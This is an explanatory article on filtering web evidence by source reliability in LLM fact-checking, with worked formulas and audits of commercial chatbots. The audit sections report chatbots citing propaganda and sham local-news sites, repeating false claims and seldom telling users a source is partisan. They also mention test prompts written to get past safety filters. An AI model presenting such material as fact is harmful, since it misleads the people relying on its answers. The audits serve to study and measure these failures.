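# Filtering web evidence by source reliability in automated fact-checking, and what it costs in accuracy

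## How a fact-checking system uses web pages, and where a source filter fits

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a factual claim is true. Journalists at organisations such as PolitiFact and Full Fact do this by hand, and a single claim can take them several hours or days. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) divides the task into three stages: picking out a claim worth checking, finding evidence about it, and reaching a verdict. Evidence here means the web pages or passages that a system retrieves to judge a claim, whatever their quality. The verdict is the label the system gives the claim, usually "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence".

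In most current systems, a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to answer questions in prose, gives the verdict. The system searches for web pages and adds their text to the model's input, so that the answer draws on them and not only on what the model learned in training. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. If the system uses a general search engine without restricting sources (open web search), the evidence may come from a ministry, a newspaper, a hobbyist's blog or a propaganda site. Many builders therefore add a source filter, which is any rule that removes retrieved pages because of the website they come from. The filter removes misinformation, but it also removes pages that would have settled the claim, so a system can be less accurate with a filter than without one.

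### One claim from search to verdict

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, or standard test set, of 1,913 claims taken from language models' answers to questions about rumours on Japanese social media. One question was whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. A model answered that there is normally a fee, and that sentence became a claim to check.

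A second language model turns such a claim into a keyword query such as "Japan ambulance call fee free of charge". Niwa and colleagues sent each query to Google and kept at most ten pages per claim from the top 30 results. Whole pages are long, so in their most realistic test they used only a 600-character window from each page, around the paragraph nearest to the search engine's snippet. They then gave the claim and the windows to the model under test, which labeled the claim. For the ambulance claim, one page contained the statement that ambulance users in Japan are not currently charged, so the correct label was "refuted".

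The selection step lets few passages through. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) built a system in which each search returns up to 40 candidate passages, and the model may read eight of them, within a total limit of 16,000 characters. A bad passage that ranks high gives the model poor evidence and takes the place of a good passage.

Suppose the best match for the ambulance query is a travel blog with the sentence "an ambulance in Tokyo will cost you 30,000 yen", and the page with the correct rule ranks too low to be passed to the model. The model has one relevant passage, which agrees with the claim, so the natural verdict is "supported". The pipeline has worked as designed, but the verdict rests on false evidence. Guo and colleagues prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because many systems don't assess the evidence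 itself.

Real pages have this effect too. Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, collected 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates, each with a true or false ruling from PolitiFact, and searched the discussion site Reddit for posts about them. In one example, a model judged a true claim correctly, then reversed its verdict after reading a post about a different period. One text concerned 2010 and the other the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the model did not account for the difference. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right on 67.3% of claims with no evidence, 46.0% when it received only misleading posts, and 65.9% when it searched the whole collection and read the top five posts. All eight models in the experiment did worse with retrieval than without it.

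The 46% is low partly because Zeng and colleagues called a post misleading if GPT-4 gave the wrong verdict after reading that post alone. The collection also contained only Reddit posts, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The experiment shows that ordinary web text can change a correct verdict to a wrong one, but not how often this happens when the results include newspapers and official pages.

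A more recent experiment, reported in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), compared the effects of false and missing evidence. A Llama model judged English claims with 80% accuracy when given correct evidence. Removing key evidence at a setting of 40% lowered accuracy to about 56%, while misleading edits at the same setting lowered it to 22%. The edits were artificial and targeted the evidence that mattered most. Still, the gap is the best argument for a source filter, because removing a false page leaves the model with missing evidence, which reduced accuracy far less than false evidence did.

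### Why systems that used only Wikipedia escaped the problem

For several years the standard test was FEVER, a 2018 dataset of 185,445 claims. Annotators wrote the claims by altering statements from Wikipedia, sometimes changing the meaning. A system had to find the right evidence sentences in a fixed copy of Wikipedia with 5.4 million pages, so it could retrieve an irrelevant page but not a hoax site.

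Guo and colleagues call it a fundamental issue that "not all available information is trustworthy", and they observe that most systems of the time implicitly trusted their source, either an encyclopedia or whatever a search engine returned. Such systems treat a claim as true if it agrees with the source. This is harmless when the claims themselves come from the encyclopedia, but it fails for claims from speeches and social media, many of which concern matters that no encyclopedia covers. A system that uses only Wikipedia in effect has the strictest kind of source filter, a list with one entry, and its builders did not have to consider what the list left out. AVeriTeC, a 2023 dataset used in many of the experiments discussed below, contains real-world claims with evidence drawn from the web, and it adds a fourth label for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence.

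### Three kinds of filter and the unrated domain

A source filter sits between retrieval and verdict. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?*, write this down compactly. Let C be the claim, E the set of retrieved texts, G a function that sorts each text into a class, and F the model that gives the verdict. Leaving images aside, the system computes

E′ = { e in E : G(e) = credible }, and then y = F(C, E′),

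where y is the verdict. F never sees what G has rejected. In their own system G is a neural network that reads the text and can also use a score for the website. In most of the filters discussed here G looks up the domain, the part of the address that names the website, and ignores the text.

A trusted-domain list is a hand-made list of the only websites from which the system accepts evidence. With a block list, the system drops the sites on the list and accepts the rest. With a ratings threshold, it looks up each site in a database of scores and keeps those above a cut-off. The database is often Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a website whose reviewers rate news outlets for bias and factual reliability. All three rules keep a well-known newspaper and drop a well-known hoax site, but they differ in how they handle an unrated domain, which is a website missing from the list or database.

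| Filter | Site known to be reliable | Site known to be unreliable | Unrated domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted-domain list | keeps it | drops it | drops it |
| Block list | keeps it | drops it | keeps it |
| Ratings threshold | keeps it | drops it | depends on a default that the builder must choose |

The last column matters because most websites are on no list. *CRED-1* (2026), a dataset suited to making a block list, merges two public collections into 2,672 low-credibility domains, but neither collection includes a hoax site that opened last week. Because a block list admits any site its makers have not yet come across, Niwa and colleagues chose a trusted-domain list, with 1,397 entries. A trusted-domain list can just as easily exclude the one page that decides a claim, if that page is on the site of a town council, a trade journal or a specialist's blog that nobody thought to list.

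Builders who use ratings have tried several ways to handle unrated sites. The system in *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025) applies thresholds for factual reporting and political bias, and gives more credit to addresses that end in .edu, .gov or .org. The suffix rule covers more sites with little effort, though anybody can register a .org address. One method in *AuthorityBench* (2026) asks a language model to score the authority of each web address from 0 to 9. This gives every domain a score, but for an obscure site the score can be little more than a guess from the name. Missing ratings also distort measurement. The credibility score in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025), an audit of chatbots' sources, averages only classified sources, so citing many unknown sites neither raises nor lowers a chatbot's score.

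Any filter that works by domain also has to accept or reject a whole website. *The Case for Claim Difficulty Assessment in Automatic Fact Checking* (2021) includes a count of the sources that PolitiFact's journalists cite. YouTube supplied 2.4% of them, Google Docs 1.8%, Twitter 1.6% and Facebook 1.1%. Together that is about 7%, perhaps because a video of a speech is the best evidence of what a politician said. Few people would put these sites on a trusted-domain list, because anyone can post on them.

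The position of the filter in the pipeline affects how much it removes. Niwa and colleagues applied their list to 30 search results and then took the best ten that remained, so lower-ranked pages could replace those removed. *From Questions to Trust Reports* (2026) looks up a continuous trust score for each page's domain and applies its final filter to the top 100 documents after re-ranking. A system that picks its five or ten pages before filtering has no lower-ranked pages to use as replacements, so the same list will leave more of its claims without evidence.

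### A rule in code and a request in the prompt

All this assumes that a program applies the filter. In *RW-Post* (2025), for example, the code discards any item whose web address contains a string such as "fact-check", so the model never receives the page.

Many services use a weaker method and put the list of preferred sites in the prompt, the instructions that the model reads before it starts. When the model runs its own searches, nothing prevents it from citing other sites. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, measured the effect on 287 questions about Iceland and the European Union. With a trusted-domain list in the prompt, 21% of citations went to listed sites, compared with 12% without it. An unlisted site may still be reliable, so these figures measure how closely the model kept to the list, not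 the quality of its sources. Because most citations still went to unlisted sites, a list in a prompt does not count as a source filter in the sense used here.

### Ranking lower and describing

A system can remove a doubtful page or, less drastically, rank it lower. The *Agentic Multi-Persona Framework for Evidence-Aware Fake News Detection* (2025) gives each page a credibility score alongside its textual similarity scores, and penalizes evidence from sites of low credibility. Better pages then take the places in the packet, but if there are none, the doubtful page still gets through and the model has something to read. This helps when the page is sound and its site is merely obscure, but a false page causes the same problem as the ambulance blog.

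The other alternative is to keep the page and tell the model about its source. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) does this with a one-word label on each piece of evidence, which rates its trust as high, medium or low. Evidence from a domain on no list is labelled "unknown" and kept. One version of the prompt instructs the model to base its verdict on the content, and to ask for another search if all the evidence on one side comes from low-trust sources. A longer form is the media background check, a short description of an outlet's ownership, leaning and record. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) tests such descriptions as a defence for AI agents that encounter false documents online. Describing sources preserves all the evidence, but the model must then decide how much the source matters, and it may give the description too much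 weight or none.

### How to score the result

Accuracy is the share of claims on which the system's verdict matches the reference label, which usually comes from professional fact-checkers. It is misleading when one label dominates, as is usually the case in collections of fact-checked claims, because journalists mostly check claims they suspect are false. Pavlíček and colleagues used a sample of 100 AVeriTeC claims, of which 66 are refuted, 21 are supported, 7 have insufficient evidence and 6 have conflicting evidence. A program that always answered "refuted" would score 66% on this sample, while their system scored 65% with hand-picked evidence and a single search.

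Macro F1 guards against this. For each label, precision is the share of the system's uses of the label that are correct, and recall is the share of the claims with that label that the system finds. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro F1 is the average of F1 over the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The program that always prints "refuted" has a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 1 on that label, which gives an F1 of 0.80. Its F1 on the other three labels is zero, so its macro F1 is 0.20, which is 46 points below its accuracy of 0.66. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, warn that accuracy and macro F1 can differ by up to 20 points for the same model when the labels are very uneven.

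A filter also changes how many claims a system can handle. Coverage is the share of claims or questions for which usable evidence remains. In the Japanese benchmark, only 2 of the 1,913 claims (0.1%) had no page from a listed domain. The list was broad and included whole classes of government, university and company addresses. Even with listed pages to read, the annotators found too little evidence to decide 559 claims (29.2%). The benchmark doesn't show how much the list contributed to this shortfall, because the annotators looked only at listed pages.

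Abstention means declining to give a verdict or answer for lack of evidence. Most benchmarks count it as an error unless the reference label is also "not enough evidence". A system can abstain even when no pages are missing. In the hand-picked condition of Pavlíček and colleagues, the system labelled 34 claims "not enough information" when the reference label was supported or refuted, and the model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. Of those 33, the model itself abstained on 15. It gave a definite verdict on the other 18, but automatic consistency checks overruled it. Measuring how a source filter affects abstentions therefore requires counts from both before and after the filter is added.

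In tests of automated fact-checking, a system may retrieve leaked evidence, which is text that already states a fact-checker's verdict on the claim being tested. For example, a system that finds PolitiFact's article on a PolitiFact claim can copy the answer. Chrysidis and colleagues object that this makes a test unrealistic, because a new rumour has no such article yet. Blocking fact-checkers' sites does not remove all leaked evidence, since other outlets repeat their findings. Schlichtkrull notes that researchers regard using old fact-checks as cheating, but that it is highly effective in daily use because false claims tend to come back. A source filter that happens to exclude fact-checking sites will therefore lower measured accuracy, and part of that drop occurs only because the system can no longer copy published verdicts.

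### A simple model of the trade-off

The two effects of a filter, better evidence and less of it, fit into one line of arithmetic. What follows is an illustration with invented numbers and does not describe any real system. Let c be coverage, a the accuracy on claims that have evidence, and f the accuracy on claims that have none, where the model must answer from memory. Overall accuracy A is then

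A = c·a + (1 − c)·f.

Write c0 and a0 for open web search, and c1 and a1 for the same system with a filter. If f is the same for both, subtracting one equation from the other shows that the filter raises accuracy only if

c1(a1 − f) > c0(a0 − f).

The difference a − f is the accuracy gained from evidence on claims that have any. The filter improves overall accuracy only if it increases this gain by a larger factor than it reduces coverage.

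Suppose open web search finds evidence for 95% of claims and the system judges 75% of those correctly. For the rest, the model relies on memory and is right 55% of the time. Overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.55 = 74.0%. If a strict filter leaves evidence for only 60% of claims but raises accuracy on them to 82%, overall accuracy falls to 0.60 × 0.82 + 0.40 × 0.55 = 71.2%, because the model judges more claims from memory. To break even at that coverage, accuracy on claims with evidence would have to reach about 87%. A gentler filter with the same 82% accuracy would break even if it left evidence for about 70% of claims.

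The result depends heavily on f, the model's accuracy without evidence. With the other numbers unchanged, the filtered system is more accurate when f exceeds 63%, because losing evidence then lowers accuracy only slightly. f can be much lower for a cautious system that abstains whenever it has no evidence, since it equals the share of those claims whose correct label is "not enough evidence". If that share is 7%, open web search scores 71.6% and the filtered system 52.0%.

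Measured values of a and f vary enough to allow either outcome. Usmanova and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 AVeriTeC claims. It was right on 81.0% from the claim alone, on 87.3% with the annotators' evidence, and on 38.1% with passages from a simple word-matching search. In that last condition a is far below f, so discarding every page would have improved accuracy. The sample is small, and the model may have seen some of these published claims in training, which would inflate f. Evidence helped in the Japanese benchmark, which offered only vetted pages. Macro F1 rose from 0.557 to 0.705 for GPT-5.1 and from 0.593 to 0.707 for Claude Sonnet 5.

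The formula treats a claim's evidence as either present or absent, but a filter can also remove some of a claim's pages and leave others. It counts all errors equally, though confidently endorsing a hoax may do more harm than abstaining. Most importantly, it assumes that claims that lose all their evidence are no harder than the rest. There is good reason to doubt this, because claims covered by major outlets keep their pages under almost any source list, and these are probably the easier ones.

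The invented numbers show how misleading this can be. Suppose that open web search was already right on 82% of the 60% of claims that later pass the filter, and on 63% of the 35% that lose their pages. Its average over both groups is the 75% assumed above. The filter has then not improved accuracy on the claims that pass, and the average rises from 75% to 82% only because it leaves out the harder claims. Einarsson and colleagues give the same caution about their own results, because a score over answered questions covers a different set of questions for each system. A fair test runs both systems on the same claims and counts all of them. If the model also knows little about the claims that lose their pages, so that f for them is 45% instead of 55%, the filtered system's accuracy falls from 71.2% to 67.7%.

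## How often unreliable websites reach chatbot answers: audits from 2025 and 2026

A source filter can make up for the evidence it removes only if unreliable pages reach the model fairly often. The best evidence on this comes from audits of commercial chatbots, in which researchers put a fixed set of questions to a product and examine the answers and their sources. About four in ten US adults use chatbots to search for information, according to Pew Research Center figures in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026). Outsiders can't see which pages a company has already removed or ranked lower, so an audit measures only what still gets through.

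### Citing a site, repeating its falsehood, and saying what it is

The headline figures range from below 1% to 90%, mainly because the auditors counted different things. Some counted citations of unreliable sites, others counted answers that repeated a falsehood from any source, and a few checked whether the answer told the reader what kind of site it relied on. A chatbot may link to a propaganda site while debunking its story, or repeat a hoax and link only to a respectable newspaper that reported it as true. An article on a campaign group's website may also be entirely accurate, though most readers would want to know who published it.

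Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, give an exact definition of a failure to disclose. For one question, one source and one answer, they compute

R = I × A × M × (1 − D),

where each letter on the right is 1 for yes and 0 for no. I records whether the source has a relationship with the subject of the question, as a campaign has with its candidate. A records whether the answer adopts the source's claim, M whether the relationship affects how a reader should take that claim, and D whether the answer discloses the relationship. R equals 1, meaning a material omission, only when I, A and M are 1 and D is 0. If the auditor cannot settle one of the four, the case stays unresolved. Zhou and colleagues tested the rule only on synthetic records, so it provides a definition but no rates. The truth of the claim does not enter the formula, and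 an accurate answer can therefore still contain an omission.

### Unreliable citations on 100 disputed claims

*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (released in October 2025 and published at the computational linguistics conference EACL in 2026) has the fullest count of citations. The researchers took 100 claims from fact-checkers' articles, 20 each on health, climate change, US politics, the Russia-Ukraine war and local matters, such as harmful chemicals in a Kenyan brand of milk. They put each claim to each assistant in six wordings, three from a user who wants to check it and three from a user who already believes it, giving 600 conversations per assistant. They used the ordinary web interface with search switched on.

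The researchers classified the cited domains using MBFC ratings for about 8,000 sites, plus some categories of their own. Government and research sites counted as credible, social media as mixed, and known disinformation sites as low. The credibility rate is the share of sources rated "mostly factual" or better, and the non-credibility rate is the share rated "low" or worse, including satire.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Perplexity | Qwen Chat |
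|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility rate | 75.2% | 71.4% | 86.3% | 80.0% |
| Non-credibility rate | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Average sources per conversation | 14 | 20 | 6 | 8 |
| Conversations citing a disinformation site | 14% | 15% | 3.5% | 4% |

About one in 50 GPT-5 citations went to a non-credible site, but because GPT-5 listed 20 sources at a time, about one in seven conversations cited a disinformation site. The rate per conversation is more useful for deciding whether to filter, since one false page can change a verdict.

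About 27% of GPT-5's sources fall under neither rate. These include sites with a mixed record and may include unrated domains. According to the main text, the researchers excluded unrated domains, but the formula in the appendix scores them zero, the same as mixed sites. If the researchers excluded them, the rates omit any hoax site that neither MBFC nor the researchers had classified. Qwen Chat cited the highest proportion of unrated sources. Its credibility rate was lowest, at 65.6%, on local claims, which often only obscure sites cover.

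The assistants would probably do worse on a fresh rumour, because every claim tested came from a published fact-check. The researchers reworded the claims to make the original article harder to find, but fact-checking sites still supplied 16% to 35% of each assistant's citations. Chatbots had a similar advantage in a test on PolitiFact claims, where PolitiFact was the most cited source and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, scored nearly 99% of the cited sources as generally credible, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*.

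Results were worse on contested subjects. GPT-4o's non-credibility rate reached 4.6% on the war in Ukraine, and the four assistants together cited about 130 disinformation sources on that topic, roughly three-quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets. The user's wording mattered less. GPT-4o's rate was 2.7% with the believer's wording and 1.8% with the checker's, and the margins of error overlap. GPT-5 switched automatically to a slower "thinking" mode in 58 conversations, where its rate was 0.4%, against 2.2% in the rest. Because the switch was automatic, differences between the questions may account for part of that gap.

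The researchers also split each answer into single factual statements and checked which sources supported them. Non-credible sources supported 1.4% of GPT-5's statements and 0.1% of Perplexity's. Qwen Chat's average was also low, at 1.0%, but when one of its answers cited a non-credible site, such sites supported about 60% of the factual statements in that answer.

### Partisan sites that look like local newspapers

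NewsGuard published a different kind of audit through Politico on 25 September 2026, before the US midterm elections. Its analysts asked seven chatbots election questions and checked the answers for citations of 12 partisan sites that resemble local news outlets, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of these sites. ChatGPT did so in 70.8% of its answers, Copilot and Perplexity in 54.2% each, Claude in 50%, Gemini in 41.7%, Meta AI in 37.5% and Grok in 29.2%.

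These percentages match counts out of 24 answers per chatbot, with 17 for ChatGPT and 7 for Grok. With so few answers, the margin of error on each figure is around 20 points either way, so the order of the chatbots in the middle means little. The 48.2% figure does not apply to election questions in general, because the prompts involved sites that NewsGuard had picked in advance. The audit also did not test whether the cited articles were false. Its more worrying finding is that 7.7% of the answers credited only a partisan site in their text, regardless of the links that followed. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published far more often in that period, which may explain much of the gap.

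A month later, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026), a report for the US broadcaster NPR, found the same weakness with a different set of sites. ChatGPT used these sites in answers about competitive House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half of those in the test, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). One of the sites, the Kalamazoo Beacon, described itself as reporting on southwest Michigan, but all 16 of its stories were about a single candidate. Google's results suggest that a search system can keep such pages out of its answers, though NPR's test doesn't show how Google did it or what else it left out.

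Sites like these are hard for a block list to catch because they are new. The Alaska Independent, which also appears in accounts of NewsGuard's audit, registered its web address on 30 May 2026, less than four months before the audit was published. A list of trusted domains would have excluded it from the first day. But it would also have excluded the Juneau Independent, the unrelated local news site that identified the organisation behind The Alaska Independent, unless someone had added the Juneau site to the list.

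### How often chatbots repeat the falsehood

NewsGuard also regularly tests whether chatbots repeat false claims. In each recent round, it put ten false claims from the news to 11 chatbots. Some prompts are leading questions, and some imitate a user who wants to spread the claim. In its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard defends this as a test of the conditions where the stakes are highest. The results therefore measure how well chatbots resist false claims under pressure, and probably overstate the error rate for ordinary questions.

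According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of responses in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. The share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard counts all remaining responses as debunks, so the share of debunks must have risen too, from about 51% to 65%. Among questions the chatbots did answer, the error rate rose from about 26% to 35%, much less than the near-doubling in the report's title. NewsGuard attributes the change to live web search, which ended most abstentions and exposed the models to unreliable pages. A source filter may partly reverse this change, reducing false answers but increasing abstentions.

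The monthly figures are too unstable to show a trend. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives a false-claim rate of 20%, a month before the 35% figure. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) gives a rate of just over 28%. Each round tests only ten claims, so a few hard ones can change the average substantially.

A chatbot that cites credible sources can still repeat false news. Euronews (2025) reported that in August 2025 Claude gave a falsehood in 10% of its answers, Gemini in 17%, ChatGPT in 40% and Perplexity in 46%. Yet Perplexity had the most credible citations of the four assistants in the 100-claim comparison, which dates from the same half-year. The two tests used different claims and prompts, so their results don't contradict each other.

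Researchers have also disputed NewsGuard's figures. In March 2025 the company reported that chatbots repeated claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts or its coding rules, used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and counted some answers as repeating a claim even though they had flagged it as disinformation. In April 2025 they ran 13 prompts through ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, four times each from Manchester and four times each from Bern. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported the false claim, and 8% referred to a Pravda site.

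Alyukov and colleagues also asked why Pravda sites appeared in answers. NewsGuard's explanation was "grooming", in which propagandists flood the web so that language models absorb or retrieve their stories. The alternative is a data void, in which reliable outlets have hardly covered a topic, so a search finds little besides Pravda sites. The 34 answers with Pravda references came from narrow prompts, 14 from questions taken from NewsGuard's report and 20 from questions that closely matched Pravda stories. Prompts about widely debunked claims produced almost no Pravda references. This supports the data void explanation, but only three of the 13 prompts were about widely debunked claims, and a propagandist can create a void by inventing a story that nobody else has reason to cover.

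If data voids are the main cause, a filter will often remove the only pages that mention a claim. The system must then abstain or answer from what the model learned in training. Abstaining may be the right response to an invented story, because a careful person who found no reliable report of the event would also withhold judgement. But the filter would also remove the only pages about a true story from a small town if no reliable source had covered it.

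### Chatbots against search engines

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) compares chatbot answers with what a person would find without a chatbot, which most audits do not do. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or aligned groups had spread since December 2025. NewsGuard and NPR wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The 30 questions were put to six chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude) and four search engines in mid-July.

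NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed the premise or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots did so about three-quarters of the time. NPR compared them with search engines by counting complete failures to challenge the story. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. The chatbots failed less often, even though this standard is generous to search engines, whose users still have to choose the right link.

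The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both. They debunked the stories most of the time, but left them unchallenged more often than the ordinary links did. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed to debunk most of those they covered, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result rests on fewer than 15 answers. Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context and links.

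NPR also checked all the links against several databases of state-controlled and state-aligned media. Chatbots and summaries mostly cited these outlets at rates similar to the search engines, so better source selection does not seem to explain why chatbots did better. The chatbots more often recognised a bad claim after retrieving it. Claude was a partial exception, because state-aligned sources appeared more often in its failed answers than in its successful ones. Those sources may have misled the model, but stories that only state media covered would produce the same pattern.

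Full Fact (2026) reported less reassuring results in the same month. Its journalists asked chatbots about false claims and fake content already circulating online, including AI-generated images, and got misinformation from more than one model. These are individual errors, not an error rate, so they cannot contradict NPR's figure of three-quarters. The models gave false answers both before and after Full Fact had written about the content, which shows that publishing a correction is not always enough.

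*Introducing NewsBench*, a study by the company Forum AI of 3,136 prompts and 12,542 answers from four chatbots, reports a much higher figure, a 90% chance that an answer to a question about the midterms is materially flawed. That figure combines factual errors, partisan slant and poor choice of sources. Just under 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), so more than half failed only on slant or sources. Forum AI also found that the answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain buried errors, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). A source filter would do little about those errors and might make them harder to notice.

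### What the reader learns about a source, and what NewsGuard sells

Chatbots do worst at telling users that a cited site is unreliable. Only one of the 168 answers in NewsGuard's election audit identified a cited site as partisan. In the test by Alyukov and colleagues, 30 answers referred to a Pravda site without using it to support the false claim, and only one explicitly flagged the site as a source of disinformation. About two-thirds warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to known disinformation campaigns. The rest presented the Pravda pages among conflicting reports, which treats a propaganda site like an ordinary news outlet.

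Chatbot answers can include warnings about unreliable sources. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT gave an answer noting that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Meta AI's answer about a false story involving Ukrainian soldiers attributed it to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and did not mention the lack of official confirmation until the sixth paragraph. No chatbot could have fully disclosed who was behind the Kalamazoo Beacon, because NPR could not find out who ran the site. Such a case might well stay unresolved under the rule of Zhou and colleagues, but a chatbot's answer could still have included the fact that every story promoted the same candidate.

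NewsGuard's browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month, now shows subscribers a reliability score beside each source that ChatGPT or Gemini cites. The Russian state news agency TASS, for example, gets 15 out of 100. NewsGuard (2026) announced the upgrade on 12 May 2026, saying that its ratings "now appear" in the two chatbots' responses, but the announcement mentions no agreement with OpenAI or Google. The extension adds the scores after the model has written its answer, so it does not filter the evidence or give the model any information about it, and people without a subscription do not see the scores.

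In June the company launched its own chatbot, NewsGuard AI, for $6 a month. NewsGuard (2026) says the chatbot draws only on 12,000 sources that its journalists rate as reliable, out of more than 36,000 they have reviewed. This is a trusted-domain list, and NewsGuard cites its audits of other chatbots as an argument for it in the launch announcement. The company therefore competes with the products it tests, and it profits if the public believes that chatbots use bad sources. This doesn't make its counts wrong, and its joint test with NPR, in which NPR analysed the answers, produced a result fairly favourable to its competitors. But NewsGuard's rates depend heavily on the claims and prompts it chooses, so its figures deserve more weight where somebody else has checked the method.

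A 2025 case reported by NewsGuard also shows a limit of filtering by its reliability scores. NewsGuard found that a false story about China sending a military cargo plane to Iran flooded search results after reliable outlets repeated it. These included The Telegraph, which NewsGuard scores at 75 out of 100, and News.com.au, which it scores at 100. A filter using those scores would have kept both pages. The airline Cargolux denied the story in a notice on its corporate website, a kind of page that a list of news outlets can easily leave out.

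## Sorting evidence into credible, unreliable and already fact-checked

NewsGuard's journalists rate websites one at a time. The builders of early web-based fact-checkers rated a few sites themselves or used a site's popularity as a substitute for a rating. Later researchers trained a classifier to sort pages.

### Hand-checked domains and popularity ranks

In *Fully Automated Fact Checking Using External Sources*, Karadzhov, Nakov and colleagues (2017) turned each claim into a query of five to ten words, sent it to Google and Bing, and skipped results from domains they considered unreliable. They made this block list by reviewing the 100 domains that appeared most often in their searches. The system was right on 80.0% of 120 test claims from the fact-checking site Snopes, compared with 66.7% for a program that always answers "false". They did not run it without the block list, so the list's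 effect on accuracy is unknown. For a second task, checking answers in a forum about life in Qatar, they used a list of trusted local sources and again did not test the system without the filter.

Checking the most frequent domains catches unreliable sites that appear often, but misses a hoax site that appears in the results for only one claim, perhaps one the site invented. Builders still make lists by hand, but some now rely on vetting done by others. For example, the Japanese list by Niwa and colleagues includes 322 domains cited at least twice on Japanese Wikipedia pages about subjects such as politics and disasters.

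In *Credibility Assessment of Textual Claims on the Web*, Popat, Mukherjee and colleagues (2016) tried to cover every site by using PageRank, which counts the links to a site and weighs their quality, and AlexaRank, which measures its traffic. They kept low-ranked sites and fed both ranks into a classifier, along with the site's identity and the language of the article. The source features raised accuracy, averaged over true and false claims, from 68.5% to 73.1%. They called the improvement slight and attributed it to the ranks measuring popularity. The Onion, a satirical newspaper, for example, had a PageRank of 7 out of 10.

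*Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015) had already shown the same problem on a larger scale. It scored websites by the accuracy of simple facts that software extracted from them. Among 2,000 random sites, this score was almost unrelated to PageRank, and 14 of 15 well-known gossip sites ranked in the top 15% by PageRank. *Belittling the Source* (Esteves and Chawla, 2018) reports that by 2018 Google had closed PageRank to the public and Alexa charged for its figures.

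In *Where the Truth Lies* (Popat, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2017), the same group replaced popularity with a track record:

reliability of a site = (articles supporting true claims + articles refuting false claims) / all its articles about the claims.

Adding this score raised the averaged accuracy from 73.8% to 82.0%. But the 4,856 Snopes claims yielded 80,421 relevant articles on 23,260 sites, about 3.5 per site, so many scores are based on very few articles. A site absent from the training data got 0.5, the same as a site that was wrong half the time. The measure also favours sites that publish debunks. One of the top-ranked sites was thatsfake.com, and the researchers had removed only Snopes's own pages from the search results, so part of the gain may come from leaked evidence.

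### Why leaked evidence got a class of its own

Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, measured how common such leaks are in MultiFC, a dataset that pairs fact-checkers' claims with Google results. They searched the evidence for fact-checkers' web addresses and for phrases that give away a verdict, and found leaks for 69.7% of 16,244 false or misleading claims. Searching for addresses alone found leaks for 55.6% of the claims, so blocking fact-checking sites would have left leaks for at least 14%. One such leak came from a Pinterest post that described reports about the singer Merle Haggard's will as fake news. The true total is higher, because a hand check of 100 claims with no detected leak found leaks for 32 of them.

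*RAEGNet* (2026), a recent detector of fake news in text and images, removes leaks in two steps. It first uses fixed rules to drop fact-checkers' pages and any text with a phrase such as "debunked", in English or Chinese. It then drops text that amounts to a complete verdict without these phrases. It keeps ordinary facts that emerged after the claim.

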